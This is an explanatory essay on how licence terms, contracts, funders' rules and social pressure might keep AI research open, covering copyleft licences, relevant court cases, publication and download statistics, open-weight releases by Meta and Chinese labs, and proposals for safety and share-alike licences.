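# Protecting open publication in AI research: licence terms, contracts and social pressure

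## What open publication covers and why competition erodes it

Open publication is the practice of making research results public so that other people can check them and build on them. It was long the norm in artificial intelligence research. University researchers made many of the early advances in machine learning and published them in journals and conference papers. In the mid-2010s, US technology companies began hiring those researchers and let them keep publishing (Hemmadi, 2024, *Publish or profit*). The promise of continued publication helped attract academics, as did the pay, according to Albergotti (2024), *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*.

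The best-known product of that arrangement is a 2017 paper by Google researchers on the transformer, the design that underlies today's large language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its success showed how much money companies could make by selling a model, and they began to reconsider what they gave away. Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that before then "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time".

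Licence terms, contracts, funders' rules or the disapproval of colleagues might preserve the old norm of open publication. Which of these could work depends on what one wants kept open, and by whom.

### What a lab can open or keep closed

A lab that publishes a result may be releasing any of six things, and it can release one while keeping the rest.

- The idea or method, for instance a way of ordering training examples so that a model learns from fewer of them.
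- The text of the paper that explains the method.
- The code that carries it out.
- The data on which the lab trained and tested its model.
- The model weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the lab's help.
- Know-how, meaning what the staff learned on the way and never wrote up. Failed experiments belong here. A paper usually reports the recipe that worked, and a competitor who also knew the twenty that did not could skip a good deal of expensive trial and error.

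Companies deliberately publish some parts of their work and withhold others. The research head at ServiceNow, a business-software firm, told Hemmadi that the company is less likely to publish on technology it is currently building into products. When it does publish, it replaces its own datasets with public ones, so readers get the method but not the data the company relies on. Cohere, a Toronto model developer, released both the model and the training datasets for Aya, which handles 101 languages, but withholds proprietary data and some performance improvements used in its commercial models.

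People also use the word "open" inconsistently when a model's training data is undisclosed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts an AI model as open source only if its developer also supplies "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard and calls a model without such disclosure "open weight". People can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, but they cannot retrace how the developer made it, so they cannot fully check it.

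### A published method and a silent rival

Suppose a lab finds a way to train a model to the same quality in less computing time. It posts a paper, the code and the weights of a model trained this way. Engineers at a rival company read the paper, get the method running in-house, improve it a little and use it to train their next product. The company sells access to that product over the internet but publishes no paper, code or weights, and doesn't acknowledge that it uses the method.

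It is unclear what, if anything, has gone wrong here. The lab's paper, code and weights are as available as they were before, and a university group can still use all of them. But the rival gained from the lab's openness, and neither the lab nor anyone else can learn from what the rival did next.

People who object to this may have either of two aims, and they often confuse the two. One is to prevent enclosure, in which someone takes openly published work and restricts others' use of it or of what is built on it. The other is to make companies publish their own work, including discoveries that don't draw on the lab's work.

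A company can satisfy either aim and fail the other. It might honour every condition on the code it borrowed and still keep all its own discoveries to itself. Or it might publish many papers, but patent a small improvement to someone else's published method and then threaten everybody who uses it. The difference matters because a lab that wants to prevent enclosure can attach conditions to the work it releases, since it owns that work. If it wants a rival's unpublished research, it has nothing to attach a condition to, because the rival owns the research and nobody outside has seen it.

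### Copyright, patents, trade secrets and contracts

Copyright protects the way something is expressed, such as the wording of a paper or the code of a program. It arises automatically and binds even people who never agreed to it. Unless an exception such as fair use applies, anyone who wants to copy, adapt or distribute the work needs permission, called a licence, which can carry conditions. US law expressly excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation from copyright, and other countries do much the same. The lab can therefore object if the rival redistributes its code in breach of the licence, but not if the rival's engineers read the paper and write their own code to do the same thing.

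A patent protects an invention, which can be a technical method. Its owner can stop anyone in the country that granted it from making, using or selling the invention, even in private and even if they arrived at the same idea independently. In principle, a patent can therefore cover the rival's in-house training runs, which copyright cannot. To get one, the lab has to apply, persuade an examiner, pay fees in each country and describe the invention publicly, and the protection ends about twenty years after filing. In Europe, a paper that appears before the application generally makes the method unpatentable, while US law lets inventors apply up to a year after their own disclosure. To enforce the patent, the lab also has to find out that the rival uses the method, which may not be evident from a product sold over the internet.

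Trade-secret law protects valuable information whose holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can sue people who obtain the information by theft or deception, or who break a duty of confidence, such as an engineer who leaves with a folder of internal results. The holder can't sue a competitor who works out the same thing independently or by taking apart a lawfully acquired product. Publication permanently ends the protection, so the lab in the example gave up any trade secret in its method when it posted the paper. The rival's improvements stay protected for as long as the rival keeps them secret.

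A contract can cover whatever the parties promise each other, including things copyright cannot protect, such as ideas. A lab could share its method only with people who promise to publish their improvements. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. People who read the lab's paper on the open web have promised nothing. If the lab gives its weights only to people who accept an access agreement, it can sue any of them who break the terms, but it usually has no contract claim against a stranger who got a copy from someone else.

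By default, the law lets a company learn from what others have made public without publishing anything itself or disclosing what it does with that knowledge. Some in the industry think this principle is worth defending. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that "you can learn from anything you can observe", in an essay described in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Zuckerberg was referring to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, but the same reasoning applies to a rival reading a paper.

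### Why a company publishes, and what it gives up

Given all that, publishing a valuable method looks like poor business. Companies have done it for years anyway, mostly for self-interested reasons.

Companies benefit from open research mainly through reputation, with recruitment close behind. The head of ServiceNow's research group told Hemmadi that the group helps show potential customers and hires that the company is serious about AI. Companies also benefit from unpaid work by outside researchers. Cohere built Aya with thousands of independent researchers, and what its staff learned went into the company's paid products. Sara Hooker, who then ran Cohere's research arm, pointed to the strong performance of the commercial Command R+ model in Arabic, Korean and Simplified Chinese.

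A company may also want everyone else to build on its work. The clearest case is Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Developers have made more than 300,000 derivative models from it, according to a count by the Qwen team reported in Zhang (2026), *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. People who have built their tools around one model family have a reason to stay with it, which benefits a company that also sells access to its models.

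Releasing weights also helps a model spread in a way that publishing a paper does not. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched a very large model, Kimi K3, and within three days had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it reaches much further than Moonshot could take it alone.

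Publishing brings these gains but gives up a head start, and the transformer is the usual example. Google patented aspects of it, but "I don’t think anybody’s paying Google for that", said Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, in a *Science* article by Celina Zhao that the blog Roughly Daily reposted. In the same article, Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry at the University of Arkansas, said that a drug company can publish a discovery and still hold a patent on it, whereas AI companies have found that they often gain little by disclosing a technical advance.

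A company has reason to publish a method when the reputation, hires and outside help it gains are worth more to it than the head start it gives up. Before ChatGPT, a head start in language models brought in little revenue, so publishing was often the better choice. Afterwards the head start became much more valuable, while the benefits of publishing stayed roughly the same. A company can also read its competitors' papers whether or not it publishes its own. Every lab might therefore be better off if all of them published, yet each might still do best by withholding its own work. The rival in the example is in this position, and it need not be acting in bad faith.

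Competition more often leads companies to withhold some of their research than to stop publishing altogether. In early 2024 Anthropic told Albergotti that it remained committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Socher thought publishing papers only makes sense once a startup is making money. When Albergotti asked the head of one major AI company about plans to publish its discoveries, the executive reacted as if the question were crazy.

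Safety is another motive for withholding research and models, alongside competition. Cohere gives both safety and business reasons for what it withholds. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, has called for a ban on open release of the most powerful models because bad actors could get hold of them. It is hard for outsiders to tell which motive explains a given decision, since either could lead a company to withhold the same information.

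The loss to the field as a whole is harder to measure. Hooker argued in 2024 that models combining text with images and sound offered a natural comparison, because they appeared after the big labs had started sharing less. Closed models of that kind were well ahead of open ones, while the gap was smaller among plain language models, which date from the more open years. This suggests that reduced sharing held open models back, though companies also had more money to spend on the newer models. The lag did not last, and by the autumn of 2026 leading open-weight models such as Kimi K3 handled images too.

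### How far openness has receded

Google DeepMind is the most-discussed case of a lab changing its publication rules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists at the lab, reported that it had made its papers harder to release. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarised the changes that week as stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's competitive edge. According to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. They also reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products, which is different from protecting a technique. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating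 its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

If the lab in the running example had followed such a rule, the rival would still have received the method, but half a year later. That delay may give the lab enough time to release a model before anyone can copy the technique, but it is a fairly mild form of closure. The tougher review probably matters more. Outsiders cannot measure its effect because they cannot count the papers that reviewers stopped or that researchers never wrote because they expected trouble. The evidence is also limited to anonymous accounts in one newspaper, although the lab did not contradict them in its reply.

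John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, and colleagues posted a preprint on 16 July 2026 that measures how much research AI "unicorns", private startups valued at more than $1 billion, have published. Ioannidis had earlier asked the same question about biotechnology, and in 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that Theranos, the blood-testing company later exposed as a fraud, had almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. The team identified all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role.

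A study of unicorn companies found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed papers and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. Together, the unicorns accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of firms received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, only eight had written five or more qualifying papers. Companies based in China consistently published more than those based in the United States.

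These numbers measure something narrower than openness. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, told *Science* that many companies now announce models and release code or data through blog posts and technical reports, a shift Ghosh calls the "blogification" of research. Ioannidis and colleagues did not track those posts and reports. To Ghosh, the venue matters little as long as a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work and build on it. By that test, a startup with no papers but a well-documented model on Hugging Face is more open than one with ten vague papers.

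The definition of a unicorn also excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, the companies that did most to establish the norm of publishing, because they are listed on the stock market. Nor does finding that a company has never published show a decline, since many of these firms may have been closed from the start. A count of papers can also overstate openness. Daniel Zhang, who works on AI policy at Stanford, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies were still publishing plenty of papers but were less likely to reveal in them how their most advanced models work.

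Longpre and colleagues come closer to measuring change over time. They obtained Hugging Face's full history of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counted each user at most once a day per model and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Automatic records rarely show what a developer disclosed about training data, so the team paid trained annotators to look it up for the 200 most downloaded models of each week. This sample contains 2,875 models and accounts for about half of all downloads. The figures below are shares of downloads in that sample.

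| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| No licence documented | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

The share of downloads going to models with available training data halved, to 39% according to the summary by Longpre and colleagues. In 2025, for the first time, models without data disclosure had more downloads than models they class as fully open source.

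Some of that fall comes from a change in what people download. Up to late 2022, about three quarters of downloads went to small models that classify or search text, whose developers mostly disclosed their data. Since then people have moved to much larger models that generate text, images or video, and the average size of a downloaded model has risen from 215 million parameters (roughly, the number of weights) to 20.8 billion. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a new kind of product whose developers kept its data closed from the start, and not that developers who used to share have stopped. Either way, it is harder to retrace how the models people now build on were made. The figures also miss the most closed part of the field, because the fully closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic can't be downloaded from Hugging Face.

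### Where Meta and the Chinese labs stood in late 2026

Papers and data have become scarcer, but weights have remained much more available, chiefly because Chinese companies release them. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, together with a technical report and key infrastructure used to train it, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At the time, the model ranked third on a widely used index of overall ability, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. A week later Alibaba promised to release the weights of its largest Qwen model, and the Shanghai company MiniMax announced similar plans, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026).

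Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year, according to Hugging Face's own data. Longpre and colleagues, who filtered the records more strictly, had found 17.1% for the year to August 2025, already ahead of the United States at 15.8%. The difference between the two counts is a poor measure of growth because they use different methods, but China leads in both.

It is uncertain how long this will last. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that China must encourage open source, and in the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

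Meta has wavered more. In early 2024 Albergotti called it the lone outlier among the big American companies, because it published its research and released its Llama models for almost anyone to use. By 2026 it was deciding model by model how much to release. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence, which lets users keep their own additions closed. In early September it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it unveiled its strongest models, Muse Wonder, and kept them closed. A few days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open under "limited commercial terms" (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse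 Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated this as a change of direction.

At least for now, Meta sells its best model and gives away an earlier one. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models closely, thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely a safety-tuned version of the older Muse Spark 1.2. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he ranks it as the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but still behind Kimi K3.

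Neither Meta's licence nor Kimi K3's does much to restrain a rival that studies the weights privately and publishes nothing. Lambert lists the main conditions of Meta's licence. A company that uses the model in a product must display the words "Built with Muse", and one that takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model. Everyone must accept an acceptable use policy, and the terms also cover the model's derivatives and outputs. The licence allows internal research and internal applications. Kimi K3's terms are similar. According to the newsletter Interconnected, companies can probably use the model in-house without paying, but need a deal with Moonshot to sell it as a service. Both developers wrote their terms to get a share of the money when someone else sells their model.

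## Copyleft licences: how they work for code and why they do not reach ideas

The licences on Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require payment when somebody else sells the model. Copyleft licences instead require anyone who passes on a work, or something derived from it, to do so on the same open terms, which for software includes sharing the source code. The programmer Richard Stallman wrote the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), for the GNU Project, which set out in the 1980s to build an operating system that anyone could study, change and share. Linux, the software at the core of most web servers and every Android phone, is licensed under version 2 of the GPL.

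Stallman wrote the GPL to stop companies from taking shared code and closing it. It works fairly well against a company that ships other people's code inside a closed product, but the silent rival in the example isn't doing that.

### Permission with a condition attached

Programmers once shared code freely, partly because it wasn't obvious that copyright applied to it. By the late 1970s it was clear that copyright did apply, and software owners could stop people from changing programs or passing them on. Richard Fontana, an IBM lawyer who specialises in open-source licences, described copyleft as a response to that new power in a talk that Brockmeier covered in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (2026). The response uses copyright itself, and it works like this:

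1. Copyright forbids anyone to copy, adapt or distribute a program without the owner's permission.
2. The GPL gives everybody that permission, provided that anyone who distributes the program also supplies its source code (the text that programmers read and edit) on the same terms.
3. A company that distributes the program and withholds the source has broken the condition, so its permission ends.
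4. Any further copies it makes or sells infringe the copyright, and the owner can sue.

A copyleft licence such as the GPL binds even people who got their copy third-hand and never signed anything, because only the licence gives them permission to distribute the program. A company that distributes the program and says it never agreed to the GPL is therefore admitting to copyright infringement. If a company builds its own features into a GPL program and sells the result, it must release the whole program under the GPL.

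Under version 2, the company can supply the source along with the program, or make a written offer, good for at least three years, to supply it on request. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), a dispute over television software, an Orange County Superior Court judge quoted the licence's definition of source code as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications", plus the scripts that control compilation and installation. A company that complies in full therefore hands over working code, but it doesn't have to explain the code or disclose the data it ran the code on or the failed experiments that led to it.

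A company that breaches the GPL does not necessarily have to publish its source code. Courts usually remedy copyright infringement by awarding money and ordering the infringer to stop. The company can keep its own code secret by taking the product off the market or replacing the GPL parts with code of its own. In practice, a company can either share the source or give up the right to distribute the GPL code.

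### Conditions and mere promises

This depends on courts treating the demand for source code as a condition of the permission. If they instead read it as a promise made in return for the permission, a user who broke it would keep the permission, and the owner could sue only for breach of contract. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and people who give their software away have trouble proving they lost anything.

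The leading American decision on this point is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project that wrote software for programming the chips in model locomotives. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into the competing software it sold, leaving out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any account of what it had changed. The project's licence, the Artistic License, required all of these. It is not a copyleft licence, but its conditions have the same legal form.

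The trial court thought the licence was so broad that Katzer had at most broken a contract, and it refused to order the company to stop. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user did certain things, and under California contract law those words normally create a condition. The judges also rejected the idea that authors of free software have nothing at stake. Such authors gain reputation, users and other people's improvements, and they secure those gains through the licence conditions. The GPL uses "provided that" in the same way.

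Another federal appeals court set a limit two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, argued that players who used software to play for them had broken their licence and therefore infringed its copyright. The court held that they had broken a contract but had not infringed copyright, because using such software does not copy, alter or distribute the game. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a software owner could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement. The GPL's main condition easily passes this test because it governs distribution, which is one of the rights copyright reserves to the owner. A condition about a company's general behaviour might well fail.

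### What triggers the duty to share

Under the GPL, the duty to share source code begins when someone distributes the program. Version 2 covers only "copying, distribution and modification", and a company that modifies a program but keeps the result in-house doesn't have to share the source. Version 3 more explicitly lets users run and modify a program without conditions as long as they don't pass it on.

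Stallman wrote the licence when using software meant having a copy of it. Companies later began to run programs on their own servers and let customers use them through a browser. The customer never receives a copy, so the company has distributed nothing. Fontana pointed out that in this setting "the copyleft GPL software becomes equivalent to permissive-license software".

The Affero GPL (AGPL) is meant to close that gap. Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the source code of the modified version. Two limits matter for AI. A company that runs the program unmodified has no such duty, and only people who interact with the program itself are entitled to the source, not those who benefit from it indirectly. Brockmeier reports that Fontana considers the AGPL well-intended but isn't sure it was well-designed for the problem. Businesses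 often use it for dual licensing, in which the code's owner offers it free under copyleft terms and sells exemptions to companies that want to keep their changes closed.

Neither licence requires a company to share changes that it only uses internally. A lab could pick a stricter licence, since copying and modifying a program in private still require the copyright owner's permission. The Reciprocal Public License, for example, requires companies to publish modified versions that they use in their own business. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, classes that licence as non-free, partly because it thinks people should be able to change a program for their own use without telling anyone. To enforce a stricter licence, the lab would have to find out what the rival is running in private, as with a patent.

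### Who may sue

For years the standard advice was that only copyright owners could enforce the GPL. Many breaches go unchallenged as a result, because the owners are often volunteers and a lawsuit costs far more than most of them could recover. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit that supports open-source projects, is trying to establish that anyone who receives the software can also sue.

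In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio smart television. According to *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026), Vizio's televisions contain more than a dozen packages under the GPL or its sister licence, the LGPL, and Vizio never supplied the complete source code or the scripts for compiling and installing it. The Conservancy sued as a customer in a California state court in October 2021. According to its case page, it is asking only for the source code, not for money.

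The Conservancy's main argument is that buyers are third-party beneficiaries of the GPL. On this view, the programmers and Vizio have a contract that partly exists to benefit people who receive the software, so those people can enforce it. The Conservancy had to change its position to argue this. Mitchell reported in *We Were Wrong About the GPLs* (2023) that its lawyers told the court that the Conservancy's own earlier guidance, and the Free Software Foundation's published answers to common questions, had been legally wrong.

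Vizio first tried to end the case through pre-emption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that duplicate or conflict with it. It argued that the GPL is purely a copyright licence, so a claim to enforce it is a copyright claim, which a television buyer cannot bring without owning copyright in Linux. A federal judge rejected this argument in 2022 and sent the case back to the state court. According to LWN, a Linux news site, the judge held that a promise to hand over source code goes beyond what copyright law provides, and that this "extra element" meant the contract claim was not pre-empted. In December 2023 the state court also held that federal law did not pre-empt the claim, and it refused to decide the case for Vizio without a trial (DLA Piper, 2024).

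On 4 December 2025 the judge, Sandy Leal, tentatively sided with the Software Freedom Conservancy on Vizio's duty to provide the complete source code, according to FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy vs Vizio Trial* (2026). On 23 December Leal ruled for Vizio on a narrower question, whether version 2 of the GPL obliges a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software on the television and have it still work properly. Leal held that it doesn't, because the licence states no such requirement and its drafters could easily have included one. The Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that nobody believed version 2 required this. Version 3, which does not cover Vizio's software, does require manufacturers of consumer devices to supply installation information.

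In February 2026 the judge held that the question of who may sue had to go to trial, because it depended partly on disputed evidence about what the licence was meant to achieve, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). The trial, set for 10 August 2026, was also to settle a second claim, that Vizio had made its own direct promise to customers through an on-screen menu offering the source code. The Conservancy expected a ruling three to six months after the trial ended, as quoted in Slashdot's *Yearslong Fight Over Users' Right To Tweak Smart TV Software* (2026). That would put the decision between November 2026 and about the end of February 2027.

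A copyright owner's lawsuit normally ends with the defendant paying damages or stopping the infringement. The Conservancy is asking for specific performance, an order to do what the contract says, which here means publishing the source code. Baker Botts point out that the court could make such an order even if actual harm is difficult to prove. A win for the Conservancy would also extend the right to sue from the few who own the code to everyone who bought the product. None of this would affect the rival in the example, because nobody outside the company has received a copy of anything.

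### The method itself stays free

Because copyright does not cover methods, a rival's engineers could write their own program from a lab's paper even if the lab had released its training code under the AGPL. They would not need the lab's permission, so the licence's conditions would not bind them.

The US Supreme Court established in *Baker v. Selden* (1879) that copyright in a book gives no exclusive right to the system the book describes. Charles Selden had published a book explaining a new system of book-keeping, with blank forms showing how to lay out the accounts. Baker then sold account books that used much the same system, with the columns and headings arranged differently. The holder of Selden's copyright sued and lost. The Court said that owning the system would require a patent, and that people are free to use the diagrams illustrating a method if they cannot use the method without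 them.

Congress later wrote the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act (title 17 of the US Code), and it applies however an author describes or embodies the method. The European Union's Software Directive likewise does not protect the ideas and principles that underlie a program. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to a case that closely resembles the running example. World Programming had bought copies of a statistics package from SAS Institute, studied how it behaved, and written a competing program that did the same things. The court held that the directive did not protect what a program does, the programming language it uses or the format of its data files.

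The rival takes a greater legal risk if its engineers have also read the lab's code. A program that follows another too closely can infringe copyright even if every line is different. Companies reduce this risk by using a clean room, in which one group describes what the original program does and a second group, who have never seen it, write new code from the description. Altai did something similar in the events behind *Computer Associates v. Altai*, an American case from 1992. One of its programmers had copied about 30% of a program from Computer Associates' code. When Altai found out, it locked the code away and had a new team rewrite the program. The court made Altai pay for the first version but held that the rewritten one did not infringe.

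Rewriting the code for a new training method may be quite easy, because its core can be a few lines of mathematics that any competent programmer would express in much the same way. Under *Baker*, copyright may not protect even those lines.

The table below sets out what the rival would owe in each of several situations.

| What the rival does | If the lab's code is under the GPL | If it is under the AGPL |
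| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the paper and writes its own code | Nothing | Nothing |
| Modifies the lab's code and uses it only in-house | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trains a model with the modified code and sells online access to the model | Nothing | Nothing, if customers never interact with the training code |
| Sells an online service in which customers train models using the modified code | Nothing | The modified source code, to those customers |
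| Sends customers a copy of the modified program | The modified source code | The modified source code |

The third row is the one closest to how AI companies make money. The training code does its work before the product exists, and customers deal only with the finished model. The GPL extends to a program's output only where the output itself contains part of the program, and a trained model generally doesn't contain the code that trained it. (Whether copyright protects the weights at all is a separate question.)

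Copyright excludes methods for good reason. If it covered them, a company that published a training technique could control everyone else's use of it for decades, without having to show a patent examiner that it was new. That would close off far more shared knowledge than anything the rival is doing. The lab also depends on the freedom to use published methods, since its own almost certainly builds on techniques from other people's papers.

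### A licence that spreads safety rules

The GPL's terms stay attached to code however many times people copy it and build on it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak propose a licence that would spread safety practices through AI research in the same way. They ask whether a property such as "safe" or "audited by an AI safety org" could spread as openness does under the GPL. The goal is for the first artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, to inherit that property from the code it was built on.

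They argue that this could work because AI research is cumulative. Researchers usually reuse existing code and, increasingly, existing trained models, nearly all of which come with permissive licences. If most of that material carried a safety licence, anyone who wanted to build on it would first have to commit to certain practices.

The licence would combine broad principles, like those in OpenAI's charter, with specific clauses that a court could enforce. Vendrov and Kozak concede that promising to follow principles is easy, and they note that environmental treaties seem to have worked best when they also set specific milestones. But they don't dismiss non-binding commitments. They cite the Helsinki Accords, a Cold War agreement that was not a treaty but still eased border tensions and gave legitimacy to Soviet dissidents. They would also like later versions of the licence to be able to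 override earlier ones, because many of the safety measures that will matter haven't been invented yet. They admit that such a clause could put off so many users that it would be impractical.

For enforcement they suggest a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy, perhaps with an automated test for new code, and the courts as a last resort, though courts would not deter governments. For a sufficiently drastic violation, they think the best sanction may be for everyone to stop publishing work that builds on the licensed code and models. This would somewhat defeat the purpose if the aim were to protect open publication, but their aim is safety, and openness is only a means of spreading the licence.

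A commenter on the post objected that the history of the GPL suggests the plan would fail. Large companies carefully avoid GPL software and write their own closed versions when they need the same functions. Court rulings against the few companies that violated the licence made the rest even more cautious. It is hard to imagine code so good and so difficult to reproduce that Google would accept such terms to get it, and big technology companies have more data and AI engineers than anyone else to build a substitute.

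The reply was that the GPL is close to the worst case for a company, because it prevents the company from keeping software proprietary and so can strengthen its competitors. Most of the proposed safety clauses would be much less of a burden, adding at most a little work to using or releasing the code. The exception is the clause about future versions, since companies might feel that it hands control over their future to a third party. The commenter largely accepted this and admitted to having generalised too quickly. Another reader similarly argued that a company stands to lose its profits under the GPL but could keep them all under a safety licence if it followed the safety rules.

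This is a reasonable answer for safety clauses, but it doesn't carry over to open publication. A company can accept an audit and still beat its competitors, but a licence that requires it to publish its improvements makes it give away what puts it ahead. Such a licence has the same problem as the GPL. Clauses that companies accept more readily are likely to get less out of them.

The safety licence also has legal problems. One reader doubted that anyone could turn its broad principles into terms clear enough for a lawyer to tell whether an employer was obeying them. A rule about audits concerns a company's conduct, not its copying, so a court that followed the World of Warcraft decision might treat a breach as a broken contract rather than copyright infringement. The licence would then be much harder to enforce against people who had never agreed to it. It would not cover a company that worked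 from the published papers.

### When rewriting becomes cheap

The commenter's objection assumed that only big companies could afford to write their own version of somebody else's program. AI systems that write code have weakened that assumption. In 2026 a website called Malus advertised "Clean Room as a Service", in which AI robots would recreate any open-source project from scratch and deliver code with "No attribution. No copyleft. No problems."

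Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licensing, explains in *Malus* that the site it discusses is a hoax, though many people evidently took it seriously. She accepts the legal premise that one could always escape a software licence by rewriting the program. Rewriting used to take a lot of labour, and now it doesn't. But Meeker disputes that this will put an end to copyleft.

Part of the argument is that copyleft had been declining for two decades anyway, because authors chose permissive licences. In the late 1990s, the threat of lawsuits under the GPL made large technology companies share improvements they would never have shared voluntarily. Over time, the companies found that working together on shared infrastructure made more sense than each building its own, and they kept sharing without being forced. Lawsuits are now rare, and almost all enforcement is by persuasion.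 More than 100 major contributors to the Linux kernel signed a statement that calls legal action a last resort.

The view that custom does more than the licence terms has some independent support. In *How Licenses Learn*, Choksi and Grimmelmann (2024) observe that many copyleft licences require developers to supply source code only on request. Many projects nevertheless put their code online, along with its complete history of changes and long discussions of them. Choksi and Grimmelmann describe a licence as a statement of a community's values as well as a legal document, and on that view a licence can matter even if nobody sues over it.

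Meeker also argues that complying with the GPL is usually much cheaper than avoiding it. A company that rewrites Linux to escape the licence has to find its own bugs, fix its own security holes and train its own staff, because nobody else maintains its private version. Meeker cites a Linux Foundation estimate that maintaining private versions of open-source projects takes an average of 5,160 hours of labour, or $258,000, per release cycle.

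This is convincing for something like Linux, at least for now. But the estimate works out at $50 an hour for people's time, and the tools that make rewriting cheap could make maintenance cheaper too. A legal doubt also works in copyleft's favour. The people who write the new code in a clean room must not have seen the original, but an AI system may well have been trained on popular open-source code. If it reproduces parts of that code, calling the process a clean room won't help.

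Meeker's argument is much weaker for the training method in the running example. Companies share infrastructure because none of them expects to win customers by having a better private version of it. They do compete on methods that train an equally good model for less money. The method is also much smaller than an operating system, and the rival will be maintaining its own training code anyway, so keeping a private version of one technique adds little to its costs.

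Meeker does expect harm to dual licensing, a business model that depends on customers paying to escape copyleft and has already become rare. A lab that releases its code under the AGPL similarly depends on the code saving a rival enough work to make the terms worth accepting. Once an AI system can easily turn the lab's paper into working code, the rival has hardly any reason to use the licensed version.

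## Extending share-alike terms to training data and model weights

A rival with good coding tools can quickly write its own version of a lab's training code, but it can't so easily replace text that thousands of people wrote over many years, or a model that cost millions of dollars to train. Copyleft might therefore be more effective for data and weights than for code, and several researchers have looked for licence terms that would require a model to be open if its inputs were.

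Share-alike terms on a lab's training data or model weights would not bind a rival that takes only the lab's method and trains on its own data. A rival that used the lab's data or weights to build its next product might have to publish something in turn, but this depends on whether training on someone's work requires permission and whether anyone owns model weights, and neither question is settled.

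### Making a model as open as its data

*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Contextual Copyleft AI licence for programmers who want copyleft to extend to AI models trained on their code. According to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, the licence could treat a generative model trained on the code as a derivative work, and the developer who trained it would have to make key information about the model's architecture and training data freely available.

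This requires more than the GPL does, since the GPL doesn't cover the data that people run a program on. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the licence would give programmers more control and make "openwashing" (calling a model open while withholding much of what went into it) harder. They also accept that open models are easier to misuse, and in the journal version, published in February 2026, they endorse the licence only alongside strong regulation of how people use AI.

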